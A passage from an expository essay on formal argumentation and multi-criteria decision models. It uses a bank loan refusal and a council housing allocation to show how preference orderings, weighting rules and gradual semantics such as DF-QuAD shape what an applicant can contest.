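Modgil and Prakken also let an attack succeed regardless of preferences if it targets an assumption that holds only in the absence of contrary evidence. NO-PROOF, the bank's earlier reply that the applicant had sent no evidence of her leave, relies on such an assumption. CERTIFICATE therefore defeats NO-PROOF under any ranking.

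An undercutter can still be defeated. The bank could argue from its repayment records that the inference from gap to risk holds for parents too. This argument would rebut LEAVE's conclusion, and the ranking could then determine which argument prevails. But the bank would have to put its argument on record, and the applicant could examine the repayment figures behind it.

Whoever classifies an objection can therefore decide whether the ranking applies to it. The bank gains by recording LEAVE as a rebuttal, while the applicant is tempted to describe a plea for fairness as an attack on the inference. The boundary leaves room for choice. Modgil and Prakken note that designers can often write a preference as an undercutter, for example by adding a rule that blocks "birds fly" for penguins. A workable test for an attack on the inference is whether the objection would still matter to someone who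 cared only about repayment. The claim that leave does not predict default would matter to that person, but the claim that parents deserve equal treatment would not.

Two papers from 2026, *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* and *Satisfying Rationality Postulates of Structured Argumentation Through Deductive Support*, keep the exemption, but *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (2024) recognises only rebuttals. It rewrites an undercutter as a rule for the opposite conclusion, based on a principle with higher priority. LEAVE would then succeed only if someone had already ranked its principle above the bank's, which is what the applicant and the bank disagree about.

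### Comparing chains of reasoning

So far, each argument has had a single position in the ranking. In ASPIC+, an argument may contain several rules with different positions, so the system needs a way to compare whole arguments. Two popular methods are the last-link principle, which compares the final defeasible rules of the two arguments, and the weakest-link principle, which compares the lowest-ranked rule in each.

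Suppose that INCOME and BREAK each have two steps, that nobody disputes the facts, and that the bank ranks the four rules as follows, from highest to lowest:

1. Refuse applicants who are a high risk.
2. A regular salary indicates ability to repay.
3. Lend to applicants who are able to repay.
4. A gap in employment indicates high risk.

BREAK uses rules 4 and 1, and INCOME uses rules 2 and 3. Under last-link, the system compares rule 1 with rule 3, so BREAK wins and the bank refuses the loan. Under weakest-link, it compares rule 4 with rule 3, so INCOME wins and the bank lends. TOAST, an online tool for ASPIC+, has a setting for choosing between these principles. A bank that used such a tool could change its decision about this applicant by changing the setting, without altering its rules.

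*Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* reports that researchers usually consider last-link more reasonable for reasoning about norms. Weakest-link seems better suited to evidence, because a doubtful early step makes everything that depends on it doubtful. BREAK contains both kinds of step, since rule 4 is a claim about evidence and rule 1 is a policy. Under last-link, a firm policy can conceal a weak prediction, which harms the applicant because their complaint is about the prediction.

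She can avoid the problem by attacking the first step. If she argues that parental leave indicates an ordinary level of risk, and the bank ranks this rule anywhere above rule 4, her argument wins under either principle, however highly the bank ranks rule 1. This is because ASPIC+ compares an attacker only with the part of the argument it targets, here the step from gap to high risk. She could not do this in the value-based version of the case, because BREAK carried the value of prudence as a whole.

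### Arguing about the ranking

These methods take the ranking as given, whereas Modgil (2009), in *Reasoning about preferences in argumentation frameworks*, turned preferences into arguments that people can dispute. Modgil and Bench-Capon, in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, illustrate his extended frameworks with a disagreement about the weather in London. One person expects a dry day because the BBC forecast sunshine, and the other expects rain because CNN forecast it. The first says that the BBC is more trustworthy. This argument attacks the CNN forecast's attack on the BBC forecast, rather than the CNN forecast itself. The second answers that CNN has the better statistical record, and adds that statistics are a sounder basis for comparison than instinct. That last argument settles which preference prevails, and so which forecast to believe.

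An extended framework has a set of arguments, a set of attacks between them, and a set of attacks from arguments to those attacks. An argument A defeats an argument B, relative to a set S of accepted arguments, if A attacks B and no member of S attacks that attack. Arguments for opposite preferences attack each other.

In the loan case, the bank's ranking becomes an argument, PRUDENCE-FIRST, which attacks LEAVE's attack on BREAK. The applicant can answer with EQUALITY-FIRST, the argument that equal treatment should rank above prudence. The two arguments attack each other, and if nothing separates them, both are undecided. The success of LEAVE's attack is then undecided too, as are BREAK and INCOME. A bank that lends only when INCOME is in the grounded extension will still refuse. To get the loan, the applicant needs another argument for her ranking, such as that an equality statute puts fair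 treatment of parents first. That argument attacks PRUDENCE-FIRST's attack on EQUALITY-FIRST. PRUDENCE-FIRST is then out, LEAVE's attack succeeds again, and the bank must lend.

The bank might reply that the statute applies only to employers, or that banking law takes precedence over it. People can dispute any ranking, and then dispute the reasons given for it. Modgil and Bench-Capon mention moving to a fourth level to argue about which audience to prefer. The mathematics does not require an infinite regress, because the layered frameworks they study have a top level where the attacks cannot themselves be attacked. They also show how to translate such a framework into an ordinary Dung framework by adding arguments such as "LEAVE defeats BREAK" for the preferences to attack. Existing methods for finding extensions can then handle the disputes.

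The regress is a practical problem, however, and it favours whoever gains from a deadlock. If an undecided case counts as a refusal, the bank can maintain the refusal just by finding more respectable arguments for its own preference ordering. A deadline would end the exchange but wouldn't make it fair. Someone also has to choose the system's default for when disputes about that ordering remain unresolved.

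Modgil and Bench-Capon warn that including every possible ordering as an argument soon becomes impractical. Ten values have 3,628,800 orderings. But the applicant rarely needs to argue about every ordering. Ten values produce only 90 arguments of the form "this value ranks above that one", and her case depends on very few of them.

In *Reasoning about Preferences in Structured Extended Argumentation Frameworks*, Modgil and Prakken combine attacks on attacks with ASPIC+, so an argument for a preference can have its own premises and rules. If the bank defended PRUDENCE-FIRST by claiming that lending to parents after leave would endanger its depositors' money, the applicant could dispute that claim without addressing how important prudence is in general.

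### Who should set the ranking?

In Bench-Capon's account, the audience is whoever the arguments address. A loan applicant addresses the bank, so by default the bank's preference ordering decides which objections succeed. *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* even includes a definition for handling the personal preferences of a system's designers and manufacturers. The applicant has little reason to treat those preferences as binding.

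A legislature or a public agency has a better claim to fix the ordering. It can consider people outside the dispute, such as depositors and other borrowers, and apply one ordering to everyone. If applicants could supply their own rankings, each would choose one under which she won, and this applicant would have four to choose from. People with the same facts would then get different decisions only because they argued differently. A fixed ordering also lets people know before they apply, or before they take leave, how the bank will treat them.

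The people who set a preference ordering cannot foresee every case to which it will apply. Modgil and Bench-Capon cite the philosopher John Searle's point that it is unrealistic to assume a ready-made ordering, because people more often arrive at their preferences by reasoning about what to do. A legislator might sincerely rank prudence above equal treatment, then change her mind on learning that this ordering penalises people for taking parental leave. She might learn this from a challenge brought by someone who was refused. If nobody can bring such a challenge, the effect on parents may go unnoticed, because each refusal follows correctly from the ordering.

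Legislatures may also fail to produce an ordering. Suppose that one member ranks prudence first, then equal treatment, then access; another ranks equal treatment, access, prudence; and a third ranks access, prudence, equal treatment. By two votes to one, they put prudence above equal treatment, equal treatment above access, and access above prudence. Because these majority preferences form a cycle, a vote on the ranking would give the bank no usable instruction. But two of the three members, each applying their own ranking, would grant this loan, so a vote on the case itself would tell the bank what to do.

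The two positions are easier to reconcile if the right to raise a challenge is separate from the power to decide it. An applicant could be entitled to put EQUALITY-FIRST on record and receive a reasoned answer, while an agency or a court decided whether to change the ordering. Any change would have to apply to later applicants too, since otherwise the bank would be making an exception for the person who complained. A challenge to the ranking is therefore global, even when a single refusal prompts it. The applicant may also need her loan before the agency or court decides.

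An authority does not have to rank everything. In both preference-based and value-based argumentation, an attack succeeds unless the attacked argument, or the value it promotes, ranks above the attacker's, so gaps in the ranking favour the objection. If a legislature ranked prudence above access but did not rank prudence against equal treatment, LEAVE would defeat BREAK and the bank would have to lend. A law could use this default by allowing lenders to cancel an objection only through a preference that a public body had approved. A lender that wanted to rely on a ranking would then have to justify it. Such a law would also need to control how objections are classified, because a bank that could not rank an objection lower might still record it as attacking no particular argument.

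## What can be disputed when a decision comes from ranked criteria?

The bank in the loan case ranked values to decide which arguments to accept. A system can also apply ranked or weighted criteria directly to the people it compares, without treating any reason as an attack on another. Someone who loses under such a system has no opposing argument to defeat, and what they can dispute depends on how the system combines the criteria.

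Suppose a council has one vacant home and two eligible applicants. It scores each out of 10 on need, time waiting and local ties. Applicant A scores 6, 9 and 4, and applicant B scores 8, 5 and 6. A has waited much longer, while B has greater need and closer local ties.

### Ways of combining criteria

The simplest rule is a lexicographic order, in which the council compares the applicants on the most important criterion and looks at the next one only to break a tie. If need comes first, B gets the home, however long A has waited.

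In a weighted sum, a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. The council multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. With weights of 0.5 for need, 0.3 for waiting and 0.2 for local ties, A's total is (0.5 × 6) + (0.3 × 9) + (0.2 × 4) = 6.5, and B's is 6.7.

| Rule | A | B | Who gets the home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 6.5 | 6.7 | B |
| Weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 6.8 | 6.4 | A |
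| Need strictly first | 6 | 8 | B |

The weighted sum is a special case of the additive model, in which a function uᵢ converts the score on each criterion i into a value. An option x is at least as good as y if Σuᵢ(xᵢ) ≥ Σuᵢ(yᵢ). The value need not be proportional to the score, so the council could give more value to the first few years of waiting than to later ones. But the model assumes that each criterion contributes independently, so the council could not make waiting count for more when need is severe by adjusting the weights.

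Belahcene, Chevaleyre and colleagues (2018), in *Accountable Approval Sorting*, study a rule that sorts candidates into good and bad. Each criterion, or each member of a committee, either approves a candidate or does not, and a candidate is good if a sufficient coalition approves. Suppose the council approves any score of 6 or more and requires approval on two of the three criteria. Both applicants then qualify, and the council needs another way to choose between them. If it raised the threshold for need to 7, only B would qualify. A's 9 for waiting would not make up for her score on need, because the rule treats a 9 the same as a 6.

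Preferences can also depend on circumstances. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) represents such preferences as a conditional preference network, or CP-net. For each variable, the network records which other variables affect the preference over its values, and ranks those values for each combination of values the other variables can take. In one example, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and prefers white wine with fish soup but red with vegetable soup. A council might prefer to house people near their relatives, unless they are fleeing a violent relative.

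Every statement in a CP-net applies only when all else is equal, so the statements often leave a choice open. A council might hold that, all else being equal, greater need is better and longer waiting is better. Those preferences alone do not decide between A and B, because one has greater need and the other has waited longer. Conditional statements can also settle more than anyone intended, so someone who disputes a ranking may discover that nobody deliberately chose it. For example, the diner's preferences rank fish soup with red wine above vegetable soup with red wine, even though red is the wrong wine for fish soup and the right one for vegetable soup, because the diner prefers fish soup when the wine is the same.

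### What applicant A can dispute

Suppose the council uses weights of 0.5 for need, 0.3 for waiting and 0.2 for local ties, so that A loses to B by 0.2. A could challenge one of her own scores. She would get the home with one more point for need, which would raise her total to 7.0, or one more for waiting, which would raise it to 6.8. One more point for local ties would only produce a draw. She could also argue that B's score for need is too high, but she would need information about B that the council may have to keep private.

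She could challenge the weights. B leads by two points on both need and local ties, and A leads by four on waiting. If the weights add up to 1 and waiting has weight w, A wins when 4w > 2(1 − w), or w > 1/3. How the council divides the remaining weight between need and local ties makes no difference. A therefore needs to argue only that waiting should count for more than a third of the total weight.

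A weight has meaning only in relation to the scale it multiplies. If the council scored waiting out of 20 but kept the same weights, A would win by 9.2 to 8.2. In the lecture slides *Shedding Light on Explainability of Decisions Stemming from Additive Decision Models*, Ouerdane (2026) notes that value scales have an arbitrary origin and unit, so a figure such as 0.7 on price cannot be interpreted by itself.

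The council may have overlooked a criterion, such as the distance to a hospital where A's son has regular treatment. If it added this criterion with a weight of 0.1 and reduced the other weights in proportion, A would win with a lead over B of at least two points on it. She could also dispute how the criteria are combined, arguing that 0.2 is too small a margin to decide who gets a home and that near ties should go to whoever has waited longest.

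Correcting a score is a local challenge. The other challenges are global, because a new weight, criterion or rule would apply to everyone on the waiting list. The loan applicant had no rival, but here B would lose the home if any of A's challenges succeeded, so B has as much reason to be heard as A does.

### Conclusions that hold under every compatible weighting

The council may never have chosen exact weights. Officials may find it easier to compare a few cases and let an analyst infer the weights, but Labreuche, Maudet and Ouerdane note that the information people give in interviews usually fits more than one model. UTA, an older method, selects one of these models arbitrarily. If the council's weights came from such a method, A could fairly ask why the method produced those weights rather than 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

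*Robust multiple criteria ranking using a set of additive value functions* presents a method that keeps every compatible model. One option is necessarily preferred to another if every compatible model ranks it at least as high, and possibly preferred if at least one does. Suppose the council has stated only that need matters at least as much as waiting, and waiting at least as much as local ties. Both sets of weights in the table fit that statement, so neither applicant is necessarily preferred.

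Suppose the council also judged an earlier applicant with scores of 7, 4 and 5 to be more deserving than one with 6, 7 and 4. If it uses a weighted sum, this judgement implies that waiting has a weight of at most a quarter. B then beats A by at least half a point under every compatible weighting.

This result is harder for A to dispute than one based on a single chosen weighting. She cannot win by proposing different weights unless she also persuades the council to withdraw its earlier judgement. She can still challenge a score, argue that a criterion is missing, or argue that the earlier judgement was due to something the scores did not record.

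She can also deny that every point of waiting is worth the same, since the full method does not assume that it is. *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* (Belahcene, Labreuche and colleagues, 2015) shows that an option cannot be necessarily preferred to a rival that scores better on some criterion if the rival's score there lies above the range covered by the stated comparisons. The council's earlier judgement covered waiting scores only up to 7, and A's is 9. Nothing the council has stated rules out that the step from 7 to 9 is valuable enough for her to win. To rule that out, officials would have to say how they value waits as long as hers.

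### Justifying a close result

Even when the council knows its weights, publishing them may not help an applicant understand why she lost. Belahcene and colleagues propose explaining a preference as a chain of simple comparisons. Most steps are preference swaps, in which a gain on one criterion outweighs a loss on another while everything else stays the same. (A step can also be one in which an option is at least as good on every criterion.) Under weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the council could explain its choice of B in two swaps:

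1. Two points of need outweigh three points of waiting, so B, with 8, 5 and 6, ranks above an imaginary applicant with 6, 8 and 6.
2. Two points of local ties outweigh one point of waiting, so the imaginary applicant ranks above A, with 6, 9 and 4.

A can dispute either statement without knowing the weights. She might ask whether the officials believe that two points of need outweigh three of waiting, which is not the case under weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

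Such a chain does not always exist. Suppose the council had judged only the earlier pair of applicants and had never ranked the criteria. That judgement is compatible with giving no weight to need, or none to local ties. Neither criterion alone could then be relied on to outweigh any amount of waiting, but together they would still make B the winner under every compatible weighting. An explanation would have to compare all three criteria at once. Belahcene and colleagues also prove that with three or more criteria, the shortest chain can exceed any fixed length. When each criterion has only two levels, the length is bounded, and a chain always exists if every stated preference is itself a swap between two criteria.

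*Questionable Stepwise Explanations for a Robust Additive Preference Model* (Amoussou et al., 2024) explains more cases by allowing steps that the stated preferences do not guarantee. Ouerdane gives the example of a choice between hotels, where one step is that "you might prefer" being near the city without breakfast to having breakfast far from it. The word "might" shows the user which step to question. But the conclusion follows from the stated preferences even if that step is wrong, so someone could successfully reject the explanation without changing the decision.

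More recent work, which Ouerdane's slides also describe, allows one advantage to outweigh several disadvantages, or several advantages to outweigh one. In an example with two candidates and seven subjects, the winner's lead in biology makes up for lower grades in diagnosis and epidemiology, while leads in forensic pathology and genetics together make up for a lower grade in chemistry. Explanations of these kinds covered more than 90% of comparisons on synthetic data, and more than 99% for a model that estimated whether breast tumours were benign. These figures measure how often an explanation exists, not whether people understand it or can use it to object.

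An explanation can also mislead by omission. The council could truthfully tell A that B had greater need, but that alone would not explain the result, because B's advantage on need is worth 1.0 and A's advantage on waiting is worth 1.2. B wins only when the council adds local ties. Labreuche (2011), in *A general framework for explaining the results of a multi-attribute preference model*, sought a formal basis for choosing which arguments to include, with different kinds of explanation for obvious and close results. A's letter needs to mention local ties, because they decided the case and she may be able to challenge how they were scored.

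### Consistency with earlier decisions

*Accountable Approval Sorting* considers a committee whose rule and decisions are public but whose votes are confidential. An auditor may want to check that the committee followed its rule, while a rejected candidate wants a justification of her own result. Belahcene and colleagues argue that each needs a different kind of proof.

To show the auditor that its decisions are possible under approval sorting, the committee needs only to show that, for every pair of an accepted and a rejected candidate, at least one member could have approved the first and not the second, given that member's own ranking of the candidates. It does not have to reveal which coalitions are sufficient. In an example with five members and six candidates, evidence about three members is enough.

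Passing this test is weak evidence that the committee followed the rule it announced. In the same example, a simple majority rule and a rule that lets the fifth member admit someone alone both accept the same three of the six candidates, so the auditor could not tell from the outcomes which rule the committee used. Failing the test is more informative because it shows that no fixed rule of this kind could have produced the decisions.

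To justify a rejection, the committee has to show that the result was necessary, given a set of past decisions used as reference cases. A candidate can use the same reasoning against the committee. Suppose the council sorts applicants this way and once accepted a household with scores of 6, 8 and 3. Applicant A does at least as well on every criterion, so the council cannot consistently reject her, whatever its thresholds are.

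Precedent helps A only if the council treats the right decisions as reference cases. If for years it has undervalued time spent waiting, its past decisions may make her rejection necessary. Where past decisions leave both results possible, Belahcene and colleagues suggest that the rules could require a decision in the candidate's favour, require one against her, or leave the choice to the committee. In the last case, the committee would have to disclose more about how it works.

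### Settling the facts before comparing options

A score can depend on a disputed belief. Suppose A's 6 for need relies on an inspector's report that her flat is dry, but she has a later survey that found damp. Amgoud and Prade (2009), in *Using arguments for making and explaining decisions*, propose a two-step framework that can represent both disputes. The system first decides which beliefs to accept, much as the bank decided whether to accept the certificate of parental leave. It then compares the options by the accepted arguments for and against each.

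If the survey defeats the inspector's report, the council might raise A's score for need to 8, the same as B's. A's long wait is then a reason to choose her, and B's local ties are a reason to choose B. The council still needs a principle for comparing these reasons, because the applicants would tie if it counted them, but A would win by 7.5 to 6.7 if it used the original weights.

Sometimes the evidence leaves the condition of the flat uncertain. *Using Arguments for Making Decisions* (Amgoud and Prade, 2004) builds arguments from uncertain knowledge and prioritised goals, and distinguishes pessimistic from optimistic attitudes towards the uncertainty. A pessimistic council might house A because the flat could be damp, while a more optimistic one might not. She could also dispute the council's choice of attitude.

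The system settles the facts first, so the council cannot reject A's survey just because it cares more about local ties. This does not fully separate facts from values, because whoever defined the score made a value judgement about whether damp counts as housing need at all.

### Do the weights express anyone's preferences?

All these methods start from stated preferences, which people find hard to provide. Boutilier and colleagues call extracting preferences "arduous" and warn that typical users may lack the patience or ability to give detailed ones. *Best-Worst Disaggregation* (2024) reports that inconsistency and cognitive bias often affect attempts to infer values from experts' overall judgements. It proposes asking experts for two opposite sets of comparisons to reduce the influence of whichever option they consider first.

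Ouerdane goes further and argues that there is no "ground truth" about preferences, because people are too inconsistent to have a stable true preference and construct their preferences through context, reflection and discussion. Ouerdane's slides include no new data to support this. If this is right, a weight of 0.3 for waiting may reflect the analyst's questions as much as what the officials believed beforehand.

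Robust methods have the same problem. B was necessarily preferred only because the officials had judged one earlier applicant more deserving than another. If they judged that pair differently next month, the conclusion would lose its support, even though it held under every weighting compatible with their original judgment.

The objection is weaker when a council adopts its weights as policy, because a housing rule, like a tax rate, does not have to match anyone's preferences. A could still call the weights unfair or badly chosen, but she could not refute them by showing that officials gave inconsistent answers in an interview. The objection is much stronger when the council defends its weights as a measurement of what its officials or residents want, since A can then question how reliable the measurement is.

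The council could check this fairly easily in her case by repeating its questions in a different order, or putting them to different officials, and seeing whether the weight for waiting stayed below one third. If the results fell on both sides of that figure, the council's stated preferences would not justify choosing B over A. It would have to decide by some other rule, preferably one adopted before it knew who would benefit.

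## What happens to a challenge when arguments carry numerical weights?

Arguments, like criteria, can carry numerical weights. A quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF), written ⟨A, R⁻, R⁺, τ⟩, consists of a finite set of arguments A, the attacks R⁻ and supports R⁺ between them, and a function τ that gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1. The base score is the argument's strength before its supporters and attackers are counted. A rule called a gradual semantics then computes each argument's final strength. In such a framework, an attack can weaken its target without removing it.

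One of the most common gradual semantics is DF-QuAD, short for discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) sets out its two steps. The aggregation step combines all of an argument's attackers into a single force, v⁻. If their final strengths are x₁, …, xₖ, then

v⁻ = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)…(1 − xₖ),

and v⁻ is 0 if there are no attackers. The same formula applied to the supporters gives v⁺. The influence step then moves the base score τ down or up, depending on which force is greater:

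- If v⁻ ≥ v⁺, the final strength is τ × (1 − (v⁻ − v⁺)).
- If v⁺ > v⁻, the final strength is τ + (1 − τ) × (v⁺ − v⁻).

### The loan case in numbers

Suppose the bank treats the claim that it should lend as an argument, LOAN, with a base score of 0.5. It lends if LOAN's final strength is 0.5 or more. BREAK, with a base score of 0.6, attacks LOAN, and INCOME, with a base score of 0.4, supports LOAN. No argument attacks or supports BREAK or INCOME, so both keep their base scores. The attacking force exceeds the supporting force by 0.2, so LOAN's strength falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.40 and the bank refuses the loan.

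The applicant now adds LEAVE, which attacks BREAK, and somebody gives LEAVE a base score of 0.5. BREAK's score falls to 0.6 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.30, below INCOME's 0.4. LOAN's score rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and the bank lends.

If the same person had scored LEAVE at 0.2, BREAK would have fallen only to 0.48 and LOAN would have reached 0.46, which is still a refusal. To reverse the decision, LEAVE must bring BREAK down to 0.4, so its base score x must satisfy 0.6 × (1 − x) ≤ 0.4, or x ≥ 1/3. In Dung's theory, LEAVE prevailed because nobody had answered it. With weights, an unanswered LEAVE still fails if its base score is below 1/3, so whoever assigns that score decides the case.

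Reasons can also add up, which they could not do in Dung's framework. Suppose the applicant said nothing about her leave but pointed to her record of paying rent, and the bank added RENT as a second support for LOAN, with a score of 0.4. The supporting force would be 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. LOAN would reach 0.52, and she would get the loan even though BREAK would keep its full strength.

The bank can accumulate reasons too. After LEAVE has raised LOAN to 0.55, the bank might add that she changed address recently, an argument with a weight of only 0.2. The attacking force becomes 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44, LOAN drops to 0.48, and the bank refuses her again without addressing her parental leave. The same thing happens if the bank enters one reason twice in different words, because the formula counts every entry as a separate reason. The applicant therefore needs to be able to object that two arguments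 overlap.

### Who sets the scores?

The definition of a QBAF requires base scores but does not specify how to set them. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (Civit, Rago and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems that take these scores from experts, fixed criteria or votes. In ArgEval, the treatment recommender from *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, a language model estimates the scores and users can change them.

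*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) describes software that classifies data from heating and cooling equipment. The program that writes an argument also sets its base score, so the score is not an independent assessment. An argument added by a human reviewer always gets a base score of 0.85. Under DF-QuAD, LEAVE at 0.85 would easily secure the loan, but so would any other objection to BREAK at that score, however poor. A fixed high score may be reasonable for expert employees, but a bank is unlikely to offer it to applicants.

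Akhtar and Freeman suggest separating the task of writing arguments from that of assessing them. An assessor would follow a written rubric, checking whether the source applies to the case and how direct the evidence is, and would record the reasons for each score. They report no test results and note that someone would have to check whether the scores are repeatable and improve decisions. The applicant could at least dispute a recorded reason more easily than the number 0.2.

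Civit and colleagues derive scores from a preference ordering instead, so that a person only has to rank the arguments. One of their methods gives the top argument a chosen maximum and the bottom one a chosen minimum, and spaces the rest between them. Suppose the bank ranks BREAK above INCOME and INCOME above LEAVE. With a range from 0.1 to 0.9, the scores are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, LOAN ends at 0.345, and the bank refuses. With the same ranking but a range from 0.4 to 0.6, the scores are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, LOAN ends at 0.57, and the bank lends. In Civit and colleagues' experiments, in which a robot decides how fast to feed someone who cannot eat unaided, the ranking mostly determined the choice, but settings such as the range sometimes reversed it.

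### Different formulas, different decisions

Several other gradual semantics add strengths together instead of multiplying. Let α be the total strength of an argument's supporters minus the total strength of its attackers. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, compare DF-QuAD with three such rules:

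- Quadratic energy computes E = α²/(1 + α²). The final strength is τ(1 − E) if α is negative or zero, and τ + (1 − τ)E if it is positive.
- The MLP-based semantics, named after the multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network, gives 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = ln(τ/(1 − τ)) + α.
- The restricted Euler-based semantics gives 1 − (1 − τ²)/(1 + τeᵅ).

With the same arguments, base scores and threshold, only DF-QuAD gives the applicant her loan when LEAVE has a score of 0.5:

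| Semantics | LOAN without LEAVE | LOAN with LEAVE at 0.5 | Score LEAVE needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.400 | 0.550 | 0.33 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.481 | 0.497 | 0.71 |
| MLP-based | 0.450 | 0.481 | 0.81 |
| Restricted Euler-based | 0.468 | 0.479 | no score is enough |

Under the restricted Euler-based rule, BREAK still has a strength of 0.48, above INCOME, even when LEAVE is scored at 1. To bring it below INCOME, she would need several objections to BREAK, with strengths adding up to about 2.2.

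Civit and colleagues explain that DF-QuAD is so responsive because an attacker with a strength near 1 almost eliminates its target, whatever the target's base score. Under quadratic energy, a single attacker at full strength only halves the target's strength. The researchers generated 30,000 random combinations of preferences and settings for the feeding robot. DF-QuAD and quadratic energy produced the same speed in 81% to 85% of cases, while quadratic energy and the Euler-based rule did so in 96% to 98%. Since the robot had only two speeds, some of that agreement would have arisen by chance.

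Alfano and colleagues find fault with all four rules. Under the MLP-based and restricted Euler-based semantics, an argument with a base score of 1 never loses strength. If a bank had scored BREAK at 1, LEAVE could not have weakened it, just as an attack cannot defeat a strict rule in ASPIC+. Under quadratic energy, only the difference between the total strengths of attackers and supporters matters, so if all arguments have strength 1, two unopposed attackers have the same effect as seven attackers against five supporters. Alfano and colleagues propose new formulas that avoid these results.

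Researchers also compare semantics by general principles. One is strict monotonicity, which roughly means that strengthening or weakening a reason always makes some difference. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) reports that quadratic energy satisfies this principle and DF-QuAD does not. This could matter to the applicant. Suppose the bank has another argument against lending, with strength 1. Under DF-QuAD the attacking force is then 1 whether BREAK stands or falls, so even a completely successful challenge to BREAK would not change LOAN's strength.

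The bank cannot tell from these principles which decision is right. In Alfano and colleagues' comparison, quadratic energy satisfies all twelve principles they consider and DF-QuAD fails five, yet quadratic energy is the rule under which the bank refuses a parent whose objection nobody has answered. The result was 0.497, and a slightly lower threshold would have reversed the refusal. A bank therefore has to choose the semantics, the scale for the scores and the threshold together.

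### Arguments that form a loop

In the loan case, influence runs in one direction, from LEAVE to BREAK to LOAN, and a program can compute the strengths in a single pass. If the bank had instead recorded INCOME and BREAK as attacking each other, as in the earlier frameworks, and scored both at 1, DF-QuAD would have to start from the base scores and update them repeatedly. In the first round, each argument faces an attacker of strength 1, so both fall to 0. In the second round, each faces an attacker of strength 0, so both return to 1. They alternate forever and never reach a final strength.

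Other rules have the same problem. *Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs* (2018) proves that no well-behaved semantics based on adding strengths reaches stable values for every framework. Alfano and colleagues ran their new formulas on a benchmark of frameworks with up to 3,000 arguments, and at least 95% reached stable values. Anyone whose case fell in the remainder would have no result to accept or dispute.

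One remedy is to scale down the influence of attackers and supporters until the strengths settle, but Alfano and colleagues point out that arguments can then no longer move far from their base scores. Another is to change all the strengths gradually and at the same time, so that they do not overshoot. INCOME and BREAK would then both settle at 0.5. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) reports that the gradual method has worked in every known case.

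Many researchers exclude loops, according to *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness in Quantitative Argumentation Dialogues* (2026). That is acceptable when every argument bears on one decision, but it makes some disputes hard to represent. For example, the employer's records and the public register attack each other, and a framework without loops could include only one of those attacks.

### Searching for weights that change the result

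Yin and colleagues give every attack and support an edge weight between 0 and 1, which the system multiplies by the attacker's or supporter's strength before aggregation. They describe a base score as prior belief in an argument, and an edge weight as the argument's relevance to the discussion. The bank might believe everything in LEAVE but still decide it hardly counts against BREAK. In this example, LEAVE has the same effect with a score of 1 and a weight of 0.5 as with a score of 0.5 and a weight of 1. The applicant therefore needs to see both numbers to know whether the bank doubts her or considers her leave unimportant.

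Yin and colleagues define the contestability problem as finding edge weights that give a particular argument a desired strength. Earlier work on related problems includes *The Inverse Problem for Argumentation Gradual Semantics* (2022), which looks for initial weights on the arguments themselves that would put them in a desired order.

Changing the weights of attacks and supports cannot give an argument every possible strength. For frameworks without loops, Yin and colleagues prove that an argument is strongest when every support has weight 1 and every attack has weight 0. It is weakest when the attacks on it have weight 1, its own supports have weight 0, and all other supports have weight 1 and all other attacks weight 0, which makes its attackers as strong as possible. They also prove that the argument can take any strength between these extremes, because its strength changes continuously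 with the weights.

With DF-QuAD and a base score of 0.5 for LEAVE, the strength of LOAN is

0.5 + 0.5 × (0.4i − 0.6b(1 − 0.5l)),

where i is the weight of INCOME's support, b that of BREAK's attack on LOAN, and l that of LEAVE's attack on BREAK. The maximum is 0.7, when i = 1 and b = 0. The minimum is 0.2, when i = 0, b = 1 and l = 0. If the bank required a strength of 0.8, no change to the weights could get the applicant her loan, and she would have to dispute a base score or add an argument.

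A user can easily ask for a rating that no choice of edge weights can produce. Yin and colleagues illustrate their problem with a film that a recommender system rates at 0.827 and a user who would prefer 0.3. The strengths they give for the arguments about acting, themes and writing imply, by their own theorem, that changing the edge weights could not bring the rating below about 0.78.

To guide the search, Yin and colleagues measure how sensitive the result is to each weight, using what they call a gradient-based relation attribution explanation. If changing a relation's weight by a tiny amount ε changes the strength of LOAN by d, the attribution is the limit of d/ε as ε approaches 0. It is never negative for a direct support and never positive for a direct attack. An attack on an attacker helps, so LEAVE's attack on BREAK has a positive attribution. The sign is not guaranteed when a relation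 affects the result along several paths, since it may help along one and harm along another.

The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It computes the current strength and stops if this is within 0.01 of the target.
2. It increases each weight in turn by 0.00001, recomputes the strength to estimate the attribution, and restores the weight.
3. It changes every weight in proportion to its attribution, keeping all weights between 0 and 1.
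4. It repeats these steps up to 1,000 times. If it still misses the target, it starts again from different weights.

Suppose the bank gives LEAVE's attack a weight of only 0.2 and the other relations a weight of 1. LOAN then has a strength of 0.43, and the applicant asks for 0.5. If the algorithm multiplies each attribution by 0.8 to get the change in weight, one round is enough:

| Relation | Old weight | Attribution | New weight |
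|---|---|---|---|
| INCOME supports LOAN | 1 | 0.20 | 1 |
| BREAK attacks LOAN | 1 | −0.27 | 0.784 |
| LEAVE attacks BREAK | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.32 |

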